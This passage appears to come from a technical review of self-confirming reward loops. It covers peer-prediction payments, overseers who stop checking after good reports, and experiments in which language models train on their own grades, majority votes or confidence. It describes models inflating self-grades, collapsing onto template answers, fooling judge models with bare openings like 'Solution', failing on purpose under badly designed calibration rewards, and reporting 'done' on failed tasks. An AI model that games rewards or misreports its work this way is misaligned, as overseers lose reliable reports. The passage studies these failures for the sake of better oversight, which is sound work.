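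"Always fine" is still an equilibrium under this rule, but a weak one. Against a partner who always says "fine", every strategy earns zero on average, so an evaluator loses nothing by becoming honest. Once some of the pool is honest, honesty earns more than zero, while constant reports still earn zero. Even a tiny disturbance is therefore enough to move the pool, whereas plain agreement required a disturbance of more than 76%.

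The false state is even more stable when honest judgement takes effort. If that effort costs the evaluator 0.05, honesty is worthwhile only once about a quarter of the pool is honest (0.05/0.205). The designer can lower this share by making all payments larger. The incentive to be honest also weakens as faults become rare. If a share b of tasks is faulty and each evaluator is right with probability q, honesty earns 2b(1 − b)(2q − 1)². With q = 0.9, this is 0.061 when 5% of tasks are faulty and 0.013 when 1% are.

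The rule also requires that evaluators cannot tell which task plays which role and that the tasks look alike before anyone examines them. If there are only two possible verdicts, the evaluators' observations must be positively correlated. With more than two, when one evaluator observes something, each alternative must become less likely for the other. Grades often violate this, since an essay that one reader gives a 2 may well get a 3 from the next. Shnayder and colleagues examined 104 peer-graded questions from online courses. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. Their extension of the rule can handle such cases, but the designer must know which observations tend to occur together.

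An evaluator's incentives may also depend on more than its average score. Under the three-task rule, two evaluators who always say "fine" score zero every time, whereas two honest ones in the example each score −1 about 11% of the time. If only one became honest, it would score −1 about 19% of the time, whenever it called A faulty and B fine. So if a developer discards any evaluator with a negative score, an evaluator whose partner always says "fine" is safer doing the same. Zhang and colleagues show that when an evaluator's benefit is not proportional to its score, standard peer-prediction payments no longer guarantee that honesty is an equilibrium. One remedy turns the score into the probability of winning a fixed prize, but this makes the payment a noisier measure of good work. Another, for two possible verdicts, fixes in advance how many of each an evaluator may give. If the quota is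 80 "fine" in 100 and an evaluator says "fine" every time, the scheme changes 20 randomly chosen reports to "faulty", which removes the gain from overusing the popular verdict.

### Why copies of one model strain the method

Nothing in these payments measures accuracy. They reward correlation between reports, which indicates accuracy only if the state of the work is the main thing that the evaluators' observations have in common. Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, point out that every existing scheme relies on some knowledge or assumption about how the observations are related. Some assume that, given the truth, the evaluators' observations are independent of each other. Two copies of one language model can easily violate this, because they have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. The following figures use the earlier example with 20%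 faulty tasks:

| How two evaluators report | Agreement on the same task | Agreement across tasks | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly, with independent errors | 0.82 | 0.615 | 0.205 |
| Always "fine" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Honestly, with identical errors | 1.00 | 0.615 | 0.385 |
| By an irrelevant feature that half of the tasks have | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When evaluators make identical errors, their payment nearly doubles, although their judgements are no more accurate. They would earn even more if they ignored the work and called a task "faulty" whenever its summary exceeded a certain length, provided that half of the summaries exceeded it. Shnayder and colleagues attribute this objection to Gao and colleagues, who suggested in 2016 that designers instead check a random sample of reports against ground truth.

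Shared blind spots are more relevant to false good reports. Suppose 20% of tasks are faulty, and every copy catches the half with obvious faults but misses the half with subtle ones. Two copies then always agree, and both call 10% of tasks faulty. Each earns a payment of 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. If one copy learns to catch the subtle faults, the two disagree on 10% of tasks and its payment falls to 0.16. If both learn to, each earns 0.32. Since a copy that improves alone loses payment, reporting tasks with subtle faults as sound is an equilibrium, which the payment rule helps sustain even though it was meant to reward information.

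A fairly small change to the pool of evaluators would make the false report unstable. If more than one evaluator in nine catches the subtle faults, catching them earns a higher reward than missing them. Evaluators from several developers might reach that share if they don't all have the same blind spot, whereas in a pool of identical copies with that blind spot, none catches the faults at first.

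The rule would also do little for a model that trains on agreement with itself in mathematics. Answers to different problems rarely match, so the rule has almost no agreement across tasks to subtract, and a wrong majority answer keeps nearly its full reward. Subtraction is more useful for verdicts such as "fine", which a model can give about everything.

### An overseer who checks less after good reports

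Trust can keep a false report stable even when nobody is rewarded for agreeing. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993), by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, defines the relevant concept from game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard notion, each player does what is best given correct beliefs about how the others would behave. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player still does what is best given their beliefs, but those beliefs need to be correct only about what actually happens during play. Players can be permanently wrong about situations that never arise, because they never see evidence against their beliefs.

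An overseer can keep trusting an agent that fails on 30% of its tasks but reports "done" on all of them. If checking a task costs $1 and a missed failure costs $10, checking is worthwhile when the failure rate is above 10%. An overseer who believes the rate is 5% therefore checks nothing and sees only reports of "done", as expected. Hidden failures then cost an average of $3 per task, while checking would have cost $1. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because an overseer who knew the true rate would start checking. It lasts only because the overseer, by not checking, never sees the evidence that the belief is wrong.

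An overseer can arrive at such a belief by reasonable steps. Suppose the overseer initially expects a failure rate of 20%, about as firmly as if one of five past checks had found a failure. After six clean checks, the estimate falls to one failure in eleven, or 9%, and checking no longer seems worth the effort. But an agent that fails 30% of the time has about a 12% chance of passing all six checks. If that happens, the overseer stops checking and does not discover the error. An overseer whose first checks happened to find too many failures would keep checking and discover the true rate. An overseer who expects to supervise thousands more tasks has reason to check for longer, since an accurate estimate is then worth more.

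To upset the overseer's false belief, something has to change what the overseer sees. More reports of "done" can't do this, and neither can a second model that reads only those reports. Random checks at any steady rate will eventually find a failure. At one check per hundred tasks, the first failure is found after about 333 tasks on average. User complaints can also reveal failures, though the overseer may blame the first few on user error. With no checks and no other source of evidence, the false belief can last indefinitely.

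The agent may also keep reporting false successes without having tested the alternative. If it has never admitted a failure, there is no data on how the overseer would respond. A few trial admissions during training would break the habit only if they earned more reward than an unchecked "done". Otherwise the overseer would have to change the reward.

The loop can also continue when the overseer's beliefs are correct. If the agent had really failed on 5% of its tasks, the hidden failures would have cost 0.5 per task, less than a check would. The overseer would be right not to check, and the false reports would continue in a Nash equilibrium. The overseer would have a reason to check only if checks cost less or failures cost more.

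So far the agent's failure rate has stayed the same whether or not anyone checks, but an agent that continues to learn may respond to the checking itself. Suppose a false "done" earns 1 if nobody checks it and −4 if somebody does, while an admission earns 0. False reports earn more than admissions on average only if the overseer checks fewer than 20% of tasks. At 50%, training favours admissions, and every "done" the overseer checks turns out to be true. This record shows only how the agent reports under frequent checking, but it may lead the overseer to check less. Once the rate drops below 20%, training favours false reports, and the overseer has fewer chances to notice them. To deter false reports while checking only 5% of tasks, the overseer would have to raise the penalty from 4 to more than 19.

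## Experiments that train a model on its own verdicts

Several research groups have trained language models on rewards that the models produce themselves. Most of these models are small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models usually learned to earn close to the maximum reward. Whether their work also got worse depended on the task, the kind of reward and the number of training questions.

### One self-grade, used in three ways

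Africa and Ting compared three versions of the same training. In the first, the model only does the task, and the reward is an outside grade based on ground truth. In the second, the model also grades its own answer, but this self-grade doesn't affect the reward. In the third, the self-grade is the reward. The second and third versions use identical prompts, so any extra grade inflation in the third comes from the reward and not from asking the model to grade itself.

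They trained two openly available models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. A summary's true score was its ROUGE score, which measures the overlap between its wording and a reference summary's.

When Llama's grades for its own summaries set the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under outside grading. Grade inflation on summaries was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it did not, so the reward added roughly 0.37. The 0.55 may overstate how wrong the model was about its work, because ROUGE can give a good summary a low score if it shares few words with the reference. For example, a grade of 0.75 could be reasonable for a decent summary that ROUGE scores at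 0.20.

Inflation on film reviews was only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that inflating the grade is more attractive on ambiguous tasks, where honest work is likely to earn less reward. But part of the difference may be arithmetic, because inflation cannot exceed 1 minus accuracy. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can inflate by at most 0.20, even if it gives itself full marks every time.

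Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic too, yet it still got 75% of the answers right. The grade was the only reward, so training did not directly reward correct answers, and Mistral probably kept a skill it already had. This fits the proof that giving itself the top grade maximizes a model's reward, whatever the quality of its answers.

A model that has learned to inflate its grades should keep doing so after small disturbances, because training would discourage any honest grade that fell below the running average of recent rewards. Africa and Ting did not test this. They stopped after 500 rounds, or five passes through the same 100 examples, and report no run in which they returned an inflating model to outside grading.

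### Rewarding the most common answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a self-consistency reward. As in TTRL, the reward came from a majority vote, here among 32 solutions to each question. Accuracy on unseen competition problems rose at first. On two of three training sets, it peaked at about the same level as in training with an answer key, and on all three the peak was roughly double the original model's accuracy.

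The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy again rose about as fast as with an answer key, but peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then fell steeply. As it fell, the self-made reward jumped to nearly its maximum. The model now wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Training on the easier MATH set led to a similar decline after more than two passes through the data.

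The theory for a single question predicts that the model will settle on whichever answer to that question was most common at the start. Because Shafayat and colleagues' model uses the same parameters for every question, it settled instead on one template answer for all of them. That answer produces agreement on every question, so it earns full reward even on problems the model could never solve.

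This state should withstand small disturbances for the same reason as the eight false reports in the earlier GRPO example. A lone correct answer would receive a below-average reward, so training would make correct answers rarer.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies, all of which act before the collapse:

- They stopped training early. An answer key for 1% of the DAPO problems was enough to find a good stopping point, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test.
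- They let the original model vote on all the answers once, stored the results and trained on these fixed labels. Training became much more stable and about as accurate. Many of the labels were presumably wrong, but the model could no longer change them in its own favour.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. Accuracy then kept improving through three passes and came close to that of answer-key training on the full set. Choosing the problems by the size of the majority worked without any answer key.

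### What collapse looks like under other rewards

He and colleagues compared five self-made rewards on a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, also using DAPO. One was the majority vote, and the other four measured the model's confidence in the words it generated. They tuned the settings for each reward separately. Under nearly all settings, accuracy rose and then fell, and the settings mainly affected when this happened. With the majority vote, 32 samples per question led to collapse within 180 steps and 16 samples within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass through the data. A penalty for straying from the original model delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. When He and colleagues combined everything that had helped, the model still collapsed at around step 1,000, after about four passes.

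The collapsed models behaved differently depending on the reward. One reward multiplies the probabilities of all the words in a response, which favours short responses. If the model gives each word a probability of 0.9, the reward is 0.35 for a ten-word response and less than 0.0001 for a hundred-word one. Models trained with this reward learned to write overly brief answers. Two other rewards average the model's certainty over the whole response. Models trained with these padded their responses with repeated text, because they can predict a repetition with great certainty.

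The majority vote and a measure called self-certainty, which rewards the model for concentrating its probability on few words, led to slower declines. In some settings, the model trained on self-certainty did not collapse at all, but it did not improve much either.

These differences affect how long a false good report could go unnoticed outside training. A reader would immediately see that a page of repeated phrases is worthless, even though the model earned a high reward for it. The same reader could mistake a wrong number, stated briefly and confidently, for a real answer.

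### Wrong answers that stayed in place

Collapse also depended on how many different problems the model trained on. He et al. trained on between 32 and 16,384 DAPO problems, always for 600 steps. Runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable, and those with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the smaller sizes with three random seeds, the runs with 32 problems never collapsed and those with 512 always did. Shafayat et al. saw something similar when they trained on the 30 problems of a single competition. For nearly every problem, the model settled on a single answer, but accuracy did not fall, and training stopped changing the model once its solutions agreed.

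He and colleagues attribute this to local memorisation. With few questions, the model can reach full agreement by settling on an answer to each one separately, without finding a template that fits them all. In line with this, the model trained on 32 problems moved only about half as far from its original behaviour as the one trained on 512.

He and colleagues then chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and appeared in more than 40% of its samples. One or two of the majority answers were correct in a few early steps, but none were after step 100, and agreement still rose towards its maximum. They count this run as safe because accuracy improved on two outside competitions. But on the 32 training problems, the model earned nearly full reward for wrong answers until the run ended. This run is closer to a self-confirming loop of false good reports than the runs that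 ended in nonsense, and it showed none of the usual signs of collapse.

To explain such early gains on other problems, He et al. cite the view that the model mainly learns the expected answer format, which it can learn even from problems it gets wrong. In a related test, they trained the model on six problems, one at a time, for which its highest-rewarded answers were mostly wrong. Its answers to two other problems still changed from wrong to right.

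### When checking its own work improved the model

He and colleagues got a better result by having the model check its answers instead of rewarding its confidence. They used a number puzzle called Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A correct expression is hard to find but takes only a little arithmetic to check. The model wrote an expression, then judged in response to a second prompt whether it was correct, and that verdict determined the reward.

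Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own checking. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions rose throughout. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions started above 60% accuracy and finished above 80%. So rewarding a model based on its own grades does not always lead to collapse, even when the model has only 1.7 billion parameters.

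The recovery of the verdicts is weaker evidence than the rise in correct solutions. After recovering, the verdicts matched the truth in more than half of the cases. A model that approved everything would also be right more than half the time once most of its solutions were correct, so this is not evidence that the model could still tell good solutions from bad ones. The method was also sensitive to the wording of the checking prompt. The base model, which had no instruction training, learned successfully with only one of the two prompts, a more detailed one that told it to act as a strict verifier and not to look for its own solution.

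This result may differ from Africa and Ting's for two reasons. Countdown has a definite right answer that the model can work out, while a summary does not. Africa and Ting's training also adjusted the probability of the grade itself, which directly taught the model to write high grades, whereas He and colleagues describe the verdict only as the source of the reward. If their training adjusted only the probability of the expressions, the model's standards could shift only as a side effect.

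### Taking the labels from another source

Another way to weaken the loop is to label answers using something other than the model's current answers to the same question. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tried two versions of this. In the first, a larger model rephrases each question, and the most common answer to the new wording becomes the label for the original, and vice versa. In the second, the labels come from a "teacher", a slowly updated copy of the model. At each step, the teacher's parameters move about 1% of the way towards the current model's early in training, and almost not at all by the end.

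Three existing methods, one based on the majority vote and two on confidence, collapsed on both of the training sets in this comparison. Rephrasing prevented collapse on the MATH problems but not on a version of DAPO. The slow teacher remained stable on both. After DAPO training, a model with 4 billion parameters reached these accuracies:

| Source of the reward | School-level word problems (GSM8K) | Harder problems (MATH500) |
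|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.2% | 71.2% |
| Self-certainty | 44.8% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 64.1% | 73.4% |
| Majority vote across rephrased questions | 75.9% | 73.8% |
| Majority vote of a slow teacher | 91.9% | 77.8% |
| Answer key | 85.1% | 83.6% |

The slow teacher did better than the answer key on the easier problems but recovered only about half of the gain on the harder ones. It may have postponed collapse without removing the cause, because the teacher still learns from the model it supervises. The published training curves cover roughly 300 steps, while He and colleagues' most stable run collapsed after about 1,000, although the set-ups differ in other ways. A fixed teacher would eliminate the loop, but it taught the model less. With a larger, 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the school-level problems was 88.4% with a fixed teacher and 94.0% with a slowly changing one.

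In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a model trained on its own majority vote reports an answer that contradicts its work. The question asks for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The model correctly simplifies the fraction to 109/33 and adds the two numbers to get 142, the right answer, but in the next line it gives its final answer as 0.

Hwang and Hwang kept the majority vote but added a bonus for rare answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 200 steps on 128 problems from the MATH-500 set, chosen so that the model's most common answer was wrong on exactly half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed when one answer made up at least 95% of the samples, and excluded problems on which one answer had dominated from the start. In six runs without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the remaining problems had collapsed by the end. With a bonus of 0.6, slightly above the theoretical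 threshold of 0.514, at most 2% had collapsed. As the theory predicted, adding the same bonus after GRPO's division step had little effect, and 62% to 77% of the problems collapsed.

Preventing collapse had a price. Accuracy on a single try barely improved on that of the untrained model:

| Training | Single-try accuracy | Accuracy when another model picks the best of 32 answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 60.3% |
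| Majority vote | 48.1% | 52.6% |
| Majority vote with bonus | 36.5% | 56.9% |

A model that always gave its original most common answer would score 50% on these problems, so the 48.1% largely reflects how firmly the model had settled on its first preferences. With the bonus, at least one of 32 samples was correct on 71% of the problems, compared with 56% without it. But when another model chose among the answers, the untrained model did best. On these problems, then, neither kind of training made the model more useful to someone with a reasonably good checker. Because the problems were deliberately selected to be difficult, these accuracies can't be compared with published results on the full set.

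### Training against a separate judge

The loop can also form when a second language model judges the work, because training reinforces whatever the judge approves. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a run in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model than the one being trained, compared each response with a reference solution and rewarded those it judged to match. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). The trained model had stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge consistently rewarded even though it had the correct solution.

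Many strong judge models accepted such openings, and some also accepted symbols with no words. New judges trained for the paper resist these inputs much better. This closes a known loophole but does not rule out others.

Better judges can also reduce the damage without preventing it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models against small judges of 1.7 billion parameters, while a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the same work independently. All the trained models eventually earned very high rewards from the small judges. When the judge gave its verdict without reasoning first, the independent grade fell to a very low level. When the judge did reason first, the independent grade peaked higher and declined less. That grade may have faults of its own, since it came from another language model rather than ground truth.

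In some experiments, a judge became uninformative while the work improved. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model for 150 steps against a language-model judge and also measured the results with an exact checker. The judge's reward reached 1.000, so it no longer distinguished better attempts from worse ones. The exact score on unseen tasks still rose from 0.731 to 0.865, almost matching the 0.871 from training on the exact checker. The paper attributes exploitation to a judge being too optimistic about something the model can do. A generous judge does little harm if the model never comes across behaviour that the judge wrongly approves. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict which known flaws a model will exploit, so that developers can screen a judge before training against it.

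*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues for using imperfect judges. Its experiments include an 8-billion-parameter model that trains on its own verdicts about answers to health questions. The paper did not include a dedicated test for reward hacking, and its results on legal and financial questions show a possible sign of it. The average response to these questions grew from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, just below the limit of 5,000, and by the end of training the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of responses, depending on the run. This happened with every judge. The paper acknowledges that its results don't establish whether the extra text was useful or only raised the judge's scores.

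### Whether a collapsed model stays collapsed

A fall in accuracy during one run doesn't show that the resulting state would last. The most direct test of whether it lasts is Hwang and Hwang's experiment with 64 multiple-choice questions. They started some runs from a model that had already collapsed onto one letter and slowly increased the strength of exploration. The collapse persisted until the strength reached about 0.243, the upper boundary in their theory. Four runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same value. When they held the strength constant, the collapse ended somewhat earlier.

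As the theory predicts, a model's starting point affected the result. A bonus for rare answers, added after GRPO's division step, kept a model with varied answers from collapsing at some strengths that were too weak to restore variety to a collapsed one. Hwang and Hwang state that their results do not show how to repair a collapsed model, and none of their runs on the MATH-500 problems started from a collapsed state.

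He and colleagues followed individual answers for longer. They trained the model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, for 100 rounds each, with the same reward for confidence throughout. On 22 of them, the model's confidence grew while its preferred answer stayed as right or wrong as it began. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct.

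A more demanding test would be to resume training a collapsed model, this time with an answer key. Recovery could be slow if the model hardly ever produced a correct answer for training to reinforce, but quick if it could still solve the problems. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the model still worked out 142 before answering 0, so training would only have to restore the last step. One example isn't enough to establish how often the ability to solve a problem survives.

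### Larger models and stronger starting points

In He and colleagues' comparisons, the larger models collapsed sooner. Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters collapsed considerably earlier than the 1.7-billion version, and in another family the 8-billion-parameter model collapsed about 40 steps before the 3-billion one. He and colleagues suspect that larger models respond more strongly to errors in the reward. Two pairs of small models are weak evidence of what would happen to a frontier model, which may be hundreds of times larger.

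Earlier training made a bigger difference. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on worked solutions, more than 80% of rewards stayed accurate throughout the run. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model of the same size, reward accuracy fell to almost zero by step 200. He et al. also trained seven models from three families with settings chosen to speed up collapse, and all seven collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. The models that took longest to collapse tended to gain the most from ordinary training with an answer key.

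Frontier models have had much more prior training, which suggests that they might take longer to collapse, but comparisons between models of different sizes suggest the opposite. Africa and Ting likewise leave open whether larger models would resist grade inflation or exploit it more subtly. Frontier developers also use self-judgement differently from most of these experiments. DeepSeek, for instance, anchors its model's judging in human annotations, whereas the models that collapsed under majority votes or confidence rewards had no ground truth to correct them.

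## Experiments that reward accurate self-reports

A developer can also reward a model for reports that match the facts, whether or not they are favourable. In the earlier example of eight attempts that all ended in a false "done", this change made a single honest admission the attempt with the highest reward. Someone has to establish the facts, however, and the design is easy to get wrong because some rewards for accuracy give a model an incentive to fail on purpose.

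### Why the true confidence earns the most

In much of this research, the model reports its confidence, the probability it gives that its answer is right, instead of just "done". A scoring rule then compares the confidence with the outcome. A common choice is the Brier score, from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. If q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is the squared error (q − a)², so lower is better.

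Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of question. If it states 0.7, its squared error is 0.09 when it is right and 0.49 when it is wrong, which averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it states 1.0, its error is 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, an average of 0.30. For any true success rate p, the average is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term depends only on how often the model is right. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when q equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if reporting the true probability gets the best average score. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and a, then with p at 0.7 the average penalty would be 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for stating 1.0, so the model would do better by claiming certainty.

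The Brier score alone has a loophole, however. The honest model above loses 0.21 per question, while a model that writes gibberish and states a confidence of 0 loses nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a point for a right answer:

reward = a − (q − a)²

A truthful model with success rate p now earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. When p is 0.7, it earns 0.49, compared with 0.40 for claiming certainty and 0 for failing on purpose. Better work also earns more, because p² rises with p.

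Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions with paragraphs of source text. They had removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. When the reward depended only on correct answers, the model got 63.0% right. Its average Brier score and its calibration error (the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) were both 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same two scores.

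With the combined reward, accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1%, and the calibration error fell to 0.03. But a model that stated 62% confidence for every answer would also have almost no calibration error, and a reader could not tell which of its answers to check. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It rose from 0.50, which is no better than guessing, to 0.69, so the reports had become informative but were still far from decisive.

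The improvement carried over only partly to six other sets of questions, where the calibration error averaged 0.21, compared with 0.46 after training on correctness alone. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses about its reasoning.

### When failing on purpose earns more

If a designer doubles the weight of the Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer can earn more than an honest attempt. The honest attempt earns p − 2p(1 − p) on average, where p is the chance of being right, and this is negative whenever p is below 0.5. A model with a 30% chance of being right would average −0.12 by trying and get 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

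Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, looked for this behaviour in three small models. The table gives the accuracy of one of them, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on questions similar to those of Damani and colleagues:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
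| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled Brier score, the model's accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. In eight attempts at one question near the end of training, it guessed twice, with confidences of 60% and 70%, and otherwise wrote "Unknown" or something similar with a confidence of 0. The same reward reduced accuracy almost not at all on one set of mathematics problems, but on a harder set accuracy fell to nearly zero. Training does not always find the behaviour that scores highest under the reward formula.

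"Unknown" with a confidence of 0 is an accurate report, and a user may prefer it to a bad guess. But under the Brier score alone, the model answered "Unknown" even to questions it could have answered. Its reports were accurate because answering "Unknown" guaranteed that it would fail, so they gave no information about what it was able to do.

Heavier penalties for overconfidence can also slow learning. Tan and colleagues tested a rule that gives the model no reason to fail on purpose but punishes overconfidence especially hard. On the easiest problems in the harder mathematics set, accuracy after training was 33%, compared with 53% when training rewarded only correctness. They suggest that the rule initially favours low-confidence answers, which are less often right, so the model has fewer correct answers to learn from.

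### A confidence that stuck near 10%

In three of Tan and colleagues' runs, the model's stated confidence settled near 10% and stayed there for hundreds of steps while accuracy improved. A report can therefore settle on a constant that is unfavourable on the intended scale, which here ran from 0 to 100. However, the model's written analysis often expressed high confidence just before it gave the number 10, and Tan and colleagues think it probably misread the scale as running from 0 to 10. If so, the model meant 10 as the highest possible confidence.

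A proper scoring rule might not correct this. Suppose accuracy is 40%. Stating 40% would then earn 0.09 more than stating 10%. But if the model treats 10 as the maximum, it is likely to try 8 or 9 instead, which earn slightly less than 10, so training has nothing better to reinforce. This can't be the whole explanation, because one of the three runs rewarded only correctness, and there the number had no effect on the reward.

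When Tan and colleagues repeated the runs from the same starting model, the problem mostly did not return. In everyday use, a constant report of 10% would be easier to detect than a constant all-clear, because it would prompt people to check the work and they would soon find that much of it was right.

### Confessions with a separate reward

Comparing an assistant's answer with a key often can't settle whether it did what the user wanted. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents a method, from a paper by Manas Joglekar and colleagues, in which the model gives a written account instead of a number. After the model answers, a system message requests a "confession". In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that applied, analyses whether its answer met each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

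During training, a separate judge model scores only the confession, for completeness and accuracy. This score never affects the reward for the main answer. Unlike the self-grade in Africa and Ting's experiment, which was ignored, the confession earns its own reward for accuracy. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the arrangement to an anonymous tip line, where a model can collect a reward for turning itself in and still keep what it earned by misbehaving (passage reproduced in Willison 2026). The method therefore exposes bad behaviour but does not discourage it.

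OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it admitted it had not met the requirement.

Averaged over these tests, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. This figure covers all cases, including those in which the model had nothing to confess. The model would have concealed or overlooked about 9% of its failures if it broke instructions in half of the cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth. OpenAI, however, describes the model as very likely to confess when it misbehaves.

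OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed failures to genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about deception but less so about self-confirming loops, because honest mistakes sustain them just as well.

OpenAI also trained a model using a weaker judge, which could be fooled, to grade both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, which seemed to improve but got worse according to a stronger evaluator. Over the same period, its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than an invented one that convinces the judge.

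That explanation is most plausible when a false account has to be elaborate. "I followed every instruction" is a short claim, and a judge can refute it only by finding the failure, which may be as hard as assessing the original answer. An admission is easier to verify because the judge knows where to look. A judge of limited ability could therefore reliably reward true admissions and still accept false reports of success whenever the fault is subtle.

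Admissions can also be false. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct admitted to traits it had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about four traits. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. These models had not gone through OpenAI's training, but the result is a reason to count false confessions as well as missed ones. If only missed confessions counted, a model that confessed to everything would get a perfect score, even though its confessions would not help anyone identify real failures.

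Teaching a model to confess changes the parameters it uses for its ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training a small set of additional parameters for honest reporting and keeping them switched off while the main model works. The paper also describes earlier research in which models that had learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests.

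### A model that marks its own proofs

Mathematical proofs are a difficult case for self-assessment, because a correct conclusion can rest on faulty reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained the model to predict the verifier's score, which is 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The reward, for output in the required format, is

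0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score × quality of the self-analysis)

When the verifier scores a proof 0, the model earns nothing if it scored the proof 1, and 0.24 if it scored the proof 0 and described the flaws correctly. A correct proof with an accurate self-score earns 1.00. Admitting that a proof failed therefore earns more than falsely claiming it is correct, but much less than producing a correct proof.

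Shao and colleagues measure the accuracy of the self-score as 1 minus the absolute difference between the two scores, which is not a proper scoring rule. If 70% of the model's proofs on some type of problem deserve a 1 and the rest a 0, and the model can't tell which are which, always claiming 1 gives an average accuracy of 0.7, compared with 0.5 for always claiming 0.5 and 0.3 for always claiming 0. The best policy would then be to claim 1 every time, although 30% of those reports would be false. The quality term also favours this policy, because a model that cannot find a flaw cannot describe it. The reward discourages false reports only where the model can learn to recognise its errors.

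Mathematical experts scored a sample of proofs for problems drawn from a pool of 17,503, and the verifier earned reward for matching their scores. At first, it could earn full reward for a correct score even if it invented the flaws it cited. Experts therefore also rated the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues used these ratings to train a "meta-verifier" that checks whether the reported flaws exist. With its feedback, the average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though the meta-verifier itself assigned these scores.

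As the model improved, it wrote proofs that were harder to judge, so the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to check any flaws it reported. If enough analyses agreed on a confirmed flaw, the proof received the lowest score the analyses had given. If no analysis found a confirmed flaw, the proof counted as correct. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts, but in the last two rounds the automatic procedure replaced human labelling entirely. They report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figure.

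Repeated analysis catches flaws that the verifier detects only some of the time. If each analysis has a 5% chance of detecting a particular flaw, 64 independent analyses will all miss it only about 4% of the time. If the verifier never detects that kind of flaw, more analyses don't help, and the faulty proof enters the training data labelled as correct. The proof-writing model could fail to detect the same flaws, because its training in each round starts from the verifier's parameters. In this respect the last two rounds resemble a self-confirming loop, though one that started from expert judgement.

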